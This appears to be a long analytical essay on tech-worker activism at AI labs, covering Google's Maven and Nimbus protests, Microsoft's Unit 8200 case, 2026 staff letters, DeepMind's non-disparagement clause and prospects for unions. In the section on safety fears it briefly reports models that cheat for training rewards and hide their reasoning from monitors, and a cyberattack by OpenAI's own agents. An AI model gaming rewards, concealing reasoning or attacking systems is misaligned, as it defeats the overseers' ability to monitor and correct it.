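Google's work on Maven became public in March 2018. At a staff meeting on 1 June 2018, Google said it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. According to Gizmodo, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, said at the meeting that the backlash had been terrible for the company. No other campaign against a contract has such direct evidence that staff changed the decision.

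Google also gave up fairly little by conceding. It told staff the contract was worth $9 million, although internal emails obtained by the press suggested it might grow to $250 million a year. The company could also let the contract expire instead of breaking it.

Most of the pressure came from signatures and bad publicity, but one small group withheld its work. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers refused to build an "air gap", a feature that separates a customer's computers from outside networks. Google needed the feature to bid for more sensitive government work, but postponed it after they objected. Their refusal is much closer to what Lovely recommends than the petition was.

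The Pentagon continued Maven. Palantir became the project's main software supplier, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. Google's withdrawal was also only partial at first. The Intercept reported in 2019 that the company taking over Google's Maven work would still use Google's ordinary cloud computing for some of that work.

The effects on Google itself lasted longer. In October 2018 it dropped out of bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, citing its new AI principles and a lack of the necessary security certifications. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Bloomberg, quoted in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, found that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, though Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". By then Google had removed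 its pledge on weapons, but it evidently still had a review that could stop a project. The 2018 protests are probably part of the reason it had one.

### Israel's contracts with Google and Microsoft

On 16 April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, over Project Nimbus. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in total according to the organisers. Google said it had confirmed that everyone it fired had taken part in disruption, while the organisers said some had only been standing nearby.

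A month later nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. Time reported the letter that August and found that staff had received no meaningful response.

Nimbus was much harder to give up than Maven. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the contract forbids Google and Amazon from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Even an executive who agreed with the protesters would have had to break or renegotiate the contract to withdraw.

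Management had also heard the main objection before. Sofia Liguori, the former DeepMind engineer, said in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) that staff and an outside consultancy both warned Google in advance that the contract might facilitate human rights violations, and that the recommendation was against supplying AI tools. If she is right, Google already knew of the risk, and staff who repeated the warning had little chance of changing its decision.

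At Microsoft, the decisive information came from outside the company. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the report, it hired a law firm to investigate.

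Current and former Microsoft employees had been campaigning for more than a year under the name No Azure for Apartheid. Later in August they set up a protest camp at the company's headquarters, where police arrested 18 people. Some of the protesters also occupied the office of Brad Smith, the company's president. Microsoft fired several of the employees involved. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some of the cloud and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

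Smith credited The Guardian's reporting, explaining that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy promises to customers. He did not credit the protesters, but Microsoft had just fired people, which gave him an obvious reason not to. The newspaper had also relied on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, so some staff probably did more by talking to reporters than others did by occupying an office. The protests may have made the story harder to ignore, but there is no good way to separate their effect from that of the reporting.

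Microsoft's concession was narrow. Its terms of service already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so it was enforcing an existing rule against one unit. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, which the protesters wanted it to end. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had quickly moved the data and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud.

### The letters of 2026

Staff at Google and OpenAI issued a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic. The letter asked both companies to "put aside their differences" and refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

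The letter's signatories also thought Pentagon officials were getting their way by making each company afraid that the others would give in. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*, they argued that this could work only as long as people at each company did not know the others' position. They meant the letter to provide that knowledge, but it showed only where some employees stood, and the companies' executives would decide. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline.

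OpenAI said its contract protected the same limits as Anthropic's, though some analysts found wide loopholes in it. Turner judged Google's terms to be weaker still. Google had about nine times as many signatories as OpenAI, so the number of signatures does not explain the difference. OpenAI may have had more bargaining power because it was negotiating when the Pentagon most needed a replacement for Anthropic.

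The April letter had even less chance of working, since news that Google had signed came within about a day of the letter becoming public on 27 April. By contrast, the Maven petition reached executives almost a year before the Maven contract expired.

Support had also shrunk. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in spring 2018, and nearly 5% of them signed against Maven. It had about 190,000 employees at the end of 2025, so the 600 signatures in April came from roughly 0.3% of staff. Fear of dismissal after 2024 and the closed mailing lists that Laura Nolan described could explain some of the fall.

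### Alex Turner's campaign inside DeepMind

Turner's effort began before the letters and was more ambitious. In late February he posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel asking Google to support Anthropic. More than 125 people reacted with a heart, and he wrote to them privately. Within a day or two, about 250 staff had signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to do everything in his power to stop a deal that allowed autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

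Turner then spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal for how Google could supply the military without giving up all control. It would have required human control over each use of force and banned using AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. A seven-person board, with two seats for Google's cloud business, would have advised on military contracts. The board could have delayed a deal by ten days at most, but not vetoed it. If management overruled the board, all the company's AI staff would have learned of it in a yearly report.

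Turner sent this proposal to Demis Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it, but they had still not given their evaluation when Google signed the Pentagon contract. Google would have given up little by accepting the board, but the two limits could have lost it the contract, since the Pentagon was insisting on "any lawful use".

The campaign may have had more effect on the Pentagon, Google's customer. Dean and other Google researchers signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, and Turner had recruited Dean and nearly half of the DeepMind signatories. The New York Times reported on 18 March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because of the brief and because it had abandoned Maven in 2018, and that they worried it might withdraw again. Turner reasonably claims some credit for this hesitation, which is perhaps the best evidence that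 a campaign can still affect a military contract eight years later. But nobody has shown how long the hesitation delayed the deal, and Google might even have accepted weaker terms to prove that it was reliable.

He left after the signing and published his account on 15 July, according to Kanchwala, in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*. At the time, he knew of only one other person who had resigned over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. More people had resigned by October. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report based on interviews with several people, some of whom had recently resigned from DeepMind. Google has not changed the contract in response to these departures.

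### Sofia Liguori's resignation

Liguori worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. She returned from maternity leave in August 2025 and wrote to her immediate colleagues, asking how they could work on AI for good and not mention Nimbus. A senior manager refused to let her raise the contract at a team meeting. When she posted news articles about it in internal channels, Breese reports, those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a policy on aggressive language.

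A Google DeepMind engineer stopped work the day after Google's Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, calls this a "personal sick-out". It lasted almost six months and apparently put no pressure on Google. She was one engineer on a project far from the company's main products, and she set no conditions for her return.

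She resigned on 20 October. In a letter to colleagues she wrote that she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would have "a net positive impact on society". Then she began giving interviews, which her contract forbade.

### DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism

Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job, but that the risk of Google suing her under the lifelong non-disparagement clause was "different". She broke the clause openly and told the BBC about it.

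Colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts and found similar wording. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) says two resignations that month, hers and another researcher's, prompted the checks. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. The Washington Post made the dispute public on 3 November, after examining a contract and interviewing two employees.

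*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one employee who told the newspaper that the public "deserves to know" about possible harms from AI and often has no other way of finding out.

Google's answer depended on when a person had joined and whether they had left:

- **New recruits** get a contract that no longer forbids criticism after they leave. Google said it had made this change "recently" and gave no date.
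- **Former employees** are still bound by the clause on paper, but by early November an executive had told British staff that Google would not enforce it against people who had left.
- **Current employees on older contracts** had only that same assurance about what would happen once they left. They asked Google to remove the clause from contracts they had already signed.

Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) gives the fullest account of these changes and adds that Google has not disclosed how many people the lifelong restriction covers. Hard Reset reported on 1 December that the company was considering changing the old contracts too.

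Staff had good reasons to want the change in writing. A later executive could withdraw an assurance, and somebody deciding whether to speak in 2030 might not want to rely on a remark from 2026. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes an anonymous employee who told the Post that if Google could not enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". The headline slightly misdescribes the dispute, because a non-disclosure agreement protects secrets, and staff who are free to criticise Google must still keep its information confidential.

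British law already limits such clauses. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract term is void if it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. The conditions for protection are stricter for disclosures to the press than for those to a regulator. The Act would usually not protect an engineer for saying that a lawful military contract is immoral, so the clause could still prevent DeepMind's critics from saying much of what they want to say.

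OpenAI gave up a similar restriction in May 2024, after Vox revealed that departing employees had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. Within a week, OpenAI told most former employees that it was releasing them from the agreement. This was a firmer concession than Google's because it ended the obligation itself.

Liguori probably prompted Google's assurance to former staff, which came about two weeks after she resigned. Her influence on the new contracts is less certain, because Google might have changed them before she spoke. Either way, she got a result on the clause that she could not get on Nimbus or the Pentagon. Google lost no customer by relaxing the clause, and suing a new mother for criticising the company's work in Gaza would have given her far more publicity.

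### Whether "Pacing the Frontier" moved the chief executives

The letter of 28 July asked the US government for help with tools to slow AI development. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day and more than 1,200 by the next, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). By 2 August it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026). In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call.

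The letter came partly from management, so it does not show that staff persuaded their employers. Amodei signed it himself, as SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported, and so did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own lab.

OpenAI supported the employees' open letter as a company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces its statement that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would "need to pace the rate of AI advancement". OpenAI also said it hoped to contribute to government work on the necessary tools.

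The cyberattack by OpenAI's own agents, which the company disclosed on 21 July, gave Altman a more immediate reason to change his mind. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI had paused training because of it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also quotes him telling a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. So he was talking about pacing by the end of July at the latest, whatever he thought of the letter.

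The letter probably helped in other ways. It showed each company that many of its rivals' staff, and some of their leaders, would accept a slowdown, so executives had less reason to fear that going slower would lose them researchers. It also gave executives who already wanted government action something to cite. These effects are plausible, but they would only have made a decision easier for people already inclined to take it.

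Hassabis is the best test, because neither the July hack nor a signature on the first day obviously explains his support. If he or his advisers have described what changed between July and September, their account would be better evidence than the timing. It would also help to know whether staff had privately pressed any chief executive and met resistance. Without evidence of such resistance, the letter is weak evidence of staff leverage, because there is no known refusal that staff had to overcome.

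### When another supplier takes the contract

Critics of these campaigns often say that when one company refuses a contract, another takes it, and there is plenty of evidence for this. Palantir took over Maven, Unit 8200 moved its data, and OpenAI announced its deal the day after Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) counts eight companies in the agreements the Pentagon announced on 1 May. Earlier reports listed seven, leaving out Oracle.

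Turner accepts that Musk's xAI would have supplied the Pentagon whatever Google did. He and other defenders of refusal have several replies.

Replacing a supplier that withdraws takes time, and how much depends on how specialised the work is. Other contractors were already working on Maven in 2018, and Google's departure may not have delayed the programme at all. Replacing a frontier model inside a classified network should take longer than signing a contract, because the new supplier has to install and test its system there. But a delay of a few months is useful only if somebody acts during it, for example by passing a law. Congress passed no such law between February and May.

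Refusals can also set a precedent, though companies, staff and customers may draw different lessons from them. Anthropic's refusal encouraged DeepMind's organisers. The Pentagon concluded that it should never again depend on a single AI supplier, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. With eight suppliers, it is much less vulnerable to another refusal. Google's withdrawal from Maven likewise inspired later campaigns and made officials wary of Google.

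The most promising reply is for staff at several labs to act together. Turner thinks Google might have built a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown some independence earlier. If each lab decides separately, it is hard to get all of them to refuse. Suppose only four companies could supply a good enough model, and staff at each have an even chance of making their employer refuse. The chance that all four refuse is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%. Even with a 90% chance at each company, it is only about 66%.

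Those figures assume that one company's decision does not affect another's. The joint letter was an attempt to link those decisions. If Google's executives had known that OpenAI would refuse, refusing would have hurt Google less, because no close rival would have gained the business and the government would have found it harder to punish both. But OpenAI also gains more by accepting if it knows Google will refuse. Employee solidarity does not remove that incentive unless staff can make accepting damaging for every lab.

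Some people would refuse even if they were certain that a rival would step in. The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job researching chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he declines, a keener chemist will take the job and the research will go faster. Williams thought it a mistake to treat George's convictions as just one more consideration to weigh against the others. Liguori's resignation is easier to understand as an act of conviction like George's than as an attempt to deprive the Pentagon of weapons. Conviction is a good reason to resign, even though it gives the company no commercial reason to change.

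The objection also applies only to demands about customers. If Google changes DeepMind's gag clause or gives its engineers a right to refuse military work, a competitor cannot undo that by signing a contract.

### Studies of activism by tech workers

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reviews about six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers, including the one against Maven. Belfield found some notable successes, which he attributed mainly to AI researchers' coherent shared culture and to their strong bargaining power, since many employers wanted a small number of them.

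Later events fit the shared-culture explanation better than the scarcity one. Leading AI researchers were even more sought after in 2026 than in 2018, as their pay shows, yet Google gave way in 2018 and not in 2026, so scarcity alone cannot be enough. The shared culture seems to have weakened, at least on military work, if the share of staff willing to sign a letter is a fair guide. The government had also become far more willing to punish a company that refused. Belfield thought the prospects for further activism were uncertain.

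Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, look at what happens inside a company when workers believe a product is harmful. They divide the process into three steps:

1. Workers identify a harm.
2. Somebody with authority decides whether it counts as one.
3. The company responds.

Workers justify having a say by arguing that they are subject to the system, that they built it, or that they know it better than anyone else.

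Staff at Google had no trouble identifying the problem, and Turner and Liguori both presented it to management with evidence. Their campaigns failed at the second step, the decision, which executives made alone and without having to give reasons. Turner's review board would have changed that step, as would the independent ethics body that DeepMind's unions want. Microsoft's case went differently because a newspaper forced the company to address the problem and an outside law firm examined it.

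Both studies, like most research on the subject, are weakened by relying mainly on public reports of campaigns. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) characterised 150 documented actions and then looked closely at successful ones. Such a collection would miss a project that a manager quietly dropped after three engineers complained, as well as a forgotten petition with 20 signatures. Any success rate calculated from it could therefore be too high or too low. A better study would start from a list of contracts that companies considered and trace what happened to the ones staff opposed.

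### Which demands have succeeded

Staff pressure has worked best on employment terms. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Within a week, Google stopped forcing harassment claims into private arbitration, and a few months later it extended the change to all employee disputes. The concessions on criticism at OpenAI and DeepMind also concerned employment terms. Employers give up little by making such changes, competitors can't undo them, and defending the old rules makes an employer look bad.

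Staff have had some success when a contract was small or about to expire, as with Maven, and when they could appeal to rules the company had already adopted, as with Unit 8200. In February 2019, less than a year after Google had given up Maven, Microsoft employees asked their company to cancel a $479 million contract to supply headsets to the US Army. Microsoft refused, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it would not withhold technology from elected governments.

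Staff have also got their way when powerful people in the company agreed with them, as with "Pacing the Frontier" and the revolt that restored Altman in 2023. It is hard to say how much leverage they needed in those cases.

Since 2018, staff have not made a leading AI company give up a large military contract against its executives' wishes. They also have not properly tried the method Lovely thinks would work. In these cases, only the nine engineers who refused to build the air gap withheld work that Google specifically needed, and they got what they wanted for a while. Google later built isolated systems for classified customers anyway, and Gemini now runs on the Pentagon's classified networks.

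## Whether lab staff will act together

The headline of Lovely's May post said that AI workers were "finally starting" to use their power, and his main evidence was the vote at DeepMind. Seven months later, lab staff have organised, signed letters and resigned, but no group of them has openly stopped work. The headline's "finally" also leaves out the nine engineers who refused to build Google's air gap in 2018.

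Tech workers are starting to organise again. The researcher JS Tan and the organiser Clarissa Redwine spent years trying to unionise technology companies. In Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), Redwine says that organising in the industry reached perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, and that most of the new organising is about AI.

The DeepMind campaign has gone furthest. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED, the CWU and Unite applied to the CAC on 12 November, after voluntary recognition talks failed. At the CAC's average of about 22 weeks, the case would end in mid-April 2027, so the ballot may be further off than Steinhorn suggests. Because the unions applied after 30 October, people Google hires during the case will not get a vote. Google's spokesperson said the company had listened to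 staff who want a union and to "those opposed", but nobody has published a count of either group.

### Why people who agree may still not act

The economist Mancur Olson described the basic difficulty, now called the collective action problem, in 1965. Everyone in a group may want the same thing, but each person who fights for it takes on a burden, and everyone gets the benefit whether or not they fight.

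Suppose each of DeepMind's 1,200 London staff would pay £3,000 to see Google restore its weapons pledge, and joining a campaign costs each of them £1,000 in lost pay and risk. If they all join and win, each is £2,000 better off. But one extra person joining might raise the chance of winning by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth £3 to that person. Someone who considers only their own gain will stay out.

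The risk also depends on how many others join. Suppose that, whatever the size of the protest, Google would fire 50 protesters at random, about as many as it fired in 2024. Each person's risk would be 50% in a protest of 100, but 5% in a protest of 1,000. Many people might therefore join a large protest but avoid a small one.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on these thresholds, the number of others each person must see join before joining too. The table compares two imaginary offices of 1,200 people who can all see how many have joined so far.

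| Group | Others needed in office A | Others needed in office B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 0 | 0 |
| 200 people | 100 | 150 |
| 300 people | 300 | 300 |
| 600 people | 600 | 600 |
| **Total who join** | **1,200** | **100** |

In office A, the first 100 people bring in the next 200, those 300 bring in another 300, and then everyone else joins. In office B, the second group is slightly more cautious and the campaign stops at 100. Staff in the two offices hold almost the same views, so a manager who saw only 100 protesters in office B could badly underestimate the discontent there. Organisers could easily overestimate the discontent, since an office where only 100 people cared at all would look the same.

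The joint letter of February 2026 grew in a way that fits this model, though publicity could explain the growth equally well. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that by the evening of 26 February the letter had more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, some of them anonymous. Google signatures later reached nearly 1,000, only about 0.5% of its workforce, and OpenAI signatures passed 100, between 1% and 2% of its workforce.

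A secret ballot helps staff act together because they can vote yes without exposing themselves, and nobody has to stop work until they know how many others agree. British unions must by law hold one before a strike, which is a burden but also helps them organise. Steinhorn writes that the DeepMind organisers took inspiration from a Serbian student movement with no visible leaders. This kind of anonymity is less useful than a secret ballot. It protects organisers from retaliation, but colleagues who cannot see who has joined may assume that hardly anyone has.

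Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of lab staff, so their thresholds for joining a strike are unknown. One of the closest substitutes is a report for the US government on safety concerns at leading labs. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes its co-author as saying the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". But staff can be concerned about safety without being willing to strike. An anonymous survey could ask them how many colleagues would have to stop work before they did too.

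### Dismissal, visas and loyalty

Tan tells Jacobin that technology companies used to indulge their staff because skilled workers could easily find other jobs. By his account this changed in 2022, when higher interest rates made employers less willing to spend, and many executives decided to suppress their employees' activism. He says companies aimed layoffs at diversity staff, AI ethics teams and content moderators. Redwine adds that organisers, who once had to persuade engineers that they are workers, now have to persuade them to take a bigger risk in a weaker job market.

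The weaker market matters less to leading AI researchers, who can still find work quickly, but some could lose their right to stay in the country if they lost their jobs. Someone on an American H-1B visa usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. In Britain, an employer must normally stop sponsoring a worker who goes unpaid for more than four weeks, but there is an exception for lawful industrial action. A sponsored researcher in London could therefore join a lawful six-week strike without losing their visa over the absence, but unofficial action would be much riskier.

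Loyalty to a company's mission can discourage staff from organising or give them a reason to do it. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff were more "Dario-pilled" than people at other labs, meaning devoted to Dario Amodei and the company's mission, but that some were warming to the idea of organising, partly because they worried about corporate governance that would centralise power. This is a rival's impression of Anthropic, so it deserves limited weight. At DeepMind, loyalty to the mission has become a reason to organise. The employee who wrote for ZNetwork says many colleagues joined to build AI for humanity's benefit and think the military contracts "make a mockery of that slogan".

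Nearly all of OpenAI's staff backed Sam Altman in 2023, but they now seem less attached to their leaders' views. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, Pho and Waldron (2026) found that employees had sided with their company's main competitor in electoral politics. However, supporting a different candidate is a much smaller step than refusing to work, and employees can do it without their colleagues agreeing.

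Staff may also not know how to make a strike disruptive. Jacobin cites the New York Times Tech Guild, whose well-organised strike on Election Day failed to disrupt the newspaper's operations. This example casts doubt on Sofia Liguori's claim that AI companies cannot risk strikes. Tan and Redwine recommend that workers find out what leverage they have through smaller fights over specific grievances before they start a formal union campaign. The dispute over DeepMind's non-disparagement clause was one such fight.

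### How Anthropic's flotation changes the incentives

Technology companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that vest, meaning employees receive them in stages as long as they stay. An employee who leaves or loses their job keeps the vested shares but normally forfeits the rest.

Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 made many of its employees rich. EconoTimes valued the employee equity pool at $232.5 billion at the offer price, which would be nearly $44 million each if divided equally among 5,300 employees. The typical holding must be much smaller, because early and senior staff hold far more than recent recruits and the pool may include former employees.

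An engineer might have $6 million in vested shares and $4 million that will vest over the next two years. The $6 million is hard to spend until the engineer can sell those shares, usually some months after the company goes public. After that, losing the job would no longer be a financial emergency, but it would still cost the engineer the unvested $4 million, and more if the share price rose.

Owning shares also makes a strike expensive even if the company punishes nobody, because strikers lose more money the more they damage the company. If a strike delayed a model and Anthropic's share price fell 5%, the engineer would lose $500,000 on paper. A DeepMind engineer has less of this problem, because trouble at one lab should have a smaller effect on the share price of a company as large as Alphabet.

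Sudden wealth probably makes resignations more likely and strikes less likely. People who can afford to give up their unvested shares can leave, and the colleagues who remain have more to lose. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic about ten weeks before the flotation, presumably giving up a valuable stake. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he calls on other staff to rethink their work. He is appealing to individual conscience, and each person can act on that appeal alone.

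Lab staff may have more influence before their company floats than after. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. A public staff revolt then could have undermined both claims. Anthropic's staff have missed that opportunity, but OpenAI was planning its own flotation.

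### Layoffs and the July petition

Tim Newman of TechEquity, an advocacy group, tells Axios that high pay and perks gave technology workers an "illusion of protection", which layoffs have shattered.

On 16 July 2026, members of the Alphabet Workers Union delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures to Sundar Pichai's office. They asked for guaranteed severance pay, an established policy of voluntary exit packages and an end to Google's performance review system, which grades employees on a curve. They also wanted the option to take severance as extended paid leave, which would preserve their healthcare and immigration status for longer. KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026) reports that the campaign began in January 2023, after Google laid off 12,000 people. Pichai did not meet the union's leaders, but they said they had a productive conversation with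 one of his staff.

More than seven times as many people signed this petition as had signed the April letter against classified work. Evidently more Google employees are willing to sign over job security than over work for the Pentagon, or at least fewer are afraid to. But the signatories were only about 2.4% of the workforce, and ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) puts attendance at the rally at just over 100. Most signatories presumably worked elsewhere, so the low turnout is an imprecise measure of their commitment.

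Layoffs are a weaker motive at DeepMind, which has reportedly had none in years. They have done more to motivate staff to act together at Meta, which dismissed about a tenth of its staff in May. More than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against a programme that records their mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI. The company then made a very small concession, letting them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time.

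A Meta worker in London has also begun recruiting for UTAW, the CWU branch behind the DeepMind bid, and told Bansal that 500 members would be enough to win recognition. If Meta has about 5,000 staff in Britain, 500 members would only meet the 10% test for applying to the CAC. The union would still have to win a ballot or sign up most of the workforce. The organiser said hundreds had signed up by June.

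### Fears about safety at Anthropic and OpenAI

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are more likely to act together over the technology itself. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Researchers described models that cheat to earn rewards in training and hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some employees feared executives would choose profits over safety.

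Two dozen sources cannot show what most of several thousand employees think, and people with serious worries are more likely to talk to a reporter. Some of the worried staff have also spoken publicly. After Coxon warned of extinction, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, some of the staff the labs would find hardest to replace are also the most alarmed. In October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers as leading a revolt inside the companies.

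Alarmed staff have not yet agreed on a common demand. According to Mills, some insiders think researchers can solve the control problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff also disagree about whether a lab should keep its strongest models for internal use. A strike needs a demand that the employer could meet, and these groups would probably make different ones.

Management has also given worried staff reasons to wait. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to a delay in training. Employees who believe these statements will see less need for a union. Staff also needed little courage to sign "Pacing the Frontier", since some executives had signed it too.

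Competition between labs creates a second collective action problem. Marks told Fortune that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Anthropic's researchers could all agree to stop and still worry that OpenAI would overtake them. They would need some assurance that OpenAI's staff would stop too, and a union at one company could not provide it.

### A union across several labs

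*Unions for AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a union whose members work at many AI companies and could demand a slower pace from all of them at once. The post argues that the members' expertise is hard to replace, that unions have a long record of improving safety, and that well-paid members could fund a strong organisation.

One commenter doubted that AI workers were more cautious than their managers. Workers might enjoy building the newest technology or want their shares to rise, and some researchers had reportedly left Google for OpenAI because Google moved too slowly. The proposal's author replied that workers need not be more cautious than managers, because management that has to bargain with a union would probably move more carefully than management acting alone. The author also knew of no union that had put acceleration first.

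That reply is too optimistic. Unions often defend the projects that employ their members. Unite represents workers at arms manufacturers and has campaigned for defence orders to protect their jobs. The OpenAI revolt of 2023 is also a bad sign, because staff united against the board that was supposed to restrain the company. But opinion among staff may have changed since then, given the number of people who signed "Pacing the Frontier".

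Another commenter pointed out that safety-minded people tend to gather at the lab they trust most, which leaves fewer at the others. Labs might also stop hiring applicants who seem likely to slow them down. Both would make it harder to organise the labs where a union could do the most good.

A union across labs would also have to unite staff with different motives. In London, the organisers stress Gaza and military use. One of them told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about existential risk from AI, and that this concern might be enough to start a union movement there.

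The contrast is probably more between companies than between countries. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) reports that Joshua Carroll, a Google product manager in California, became an organiser because of Google's work for Israel. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the Alphabet Workers Union urged employees to join if they feared that Google would give in. It also signed a statement with groups representing workers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, reproduced in Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026). None of the six signatories was a staff group from OpenAI or Anthropic, though most of the public warnings about extinction have come from those two companies.

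The two groups could still agree on some demands. A right to refuse work would protect both an engineer who objects to a targeting system and a researcher who thinks a training run is too dangerous. Both would also benefit from freedom to criticise their employer and from more information about how it uses its models. Suppose a campaign at one lab needs 600 people, and 350 would join over military use and another 350 over catastrophic risk. Neither group is large enough alone, but together they could succeed if no more than 100 people dropped out because they disliked the other demand.

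Lab staff would find it harder to agree on larger aims. Someone who expects AI to threaten everyone's life within a few years may see a campaign about Israel as a distraction, and may even want a safety-minded lab to supply the Pentagon. Someone who joined because of Gaza might not risk a visa to delay a training run. Separate unions with a few common demands seem more realistic than one union for everybody, especially since British and American law restrict strikes in support of another company's staff. The Alphabet Workers Union already works with UTAW, so Google's staff have the beginnings of such an alliance.

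Contractors have mostly organised without lab staff. OpenAI has no recognised union, but 150 outsourced workers for ChatGPT, TikTok and Meta formed an African content moderators' union in 2023, according to Wikipedia's *OpenAI and unions*. In September 2026, about 14,000 security officers who guard Californian offices, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, authorised a strike for better pay, healthcare and training against the staffing agencies that employ them.

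The week before that vote, Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work remotely for two days because one of the agencies had warned of a strike. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) reports that the guards' union said it had neither authorised nor threatened a strike on those days. One commenter on the forum proposal had suggested that cleaners, operations staff and hardware workers might put pressure on AI companies if engineers would not. The guards' dispute only weakly supports this idea, since the researchers could keep working from home.
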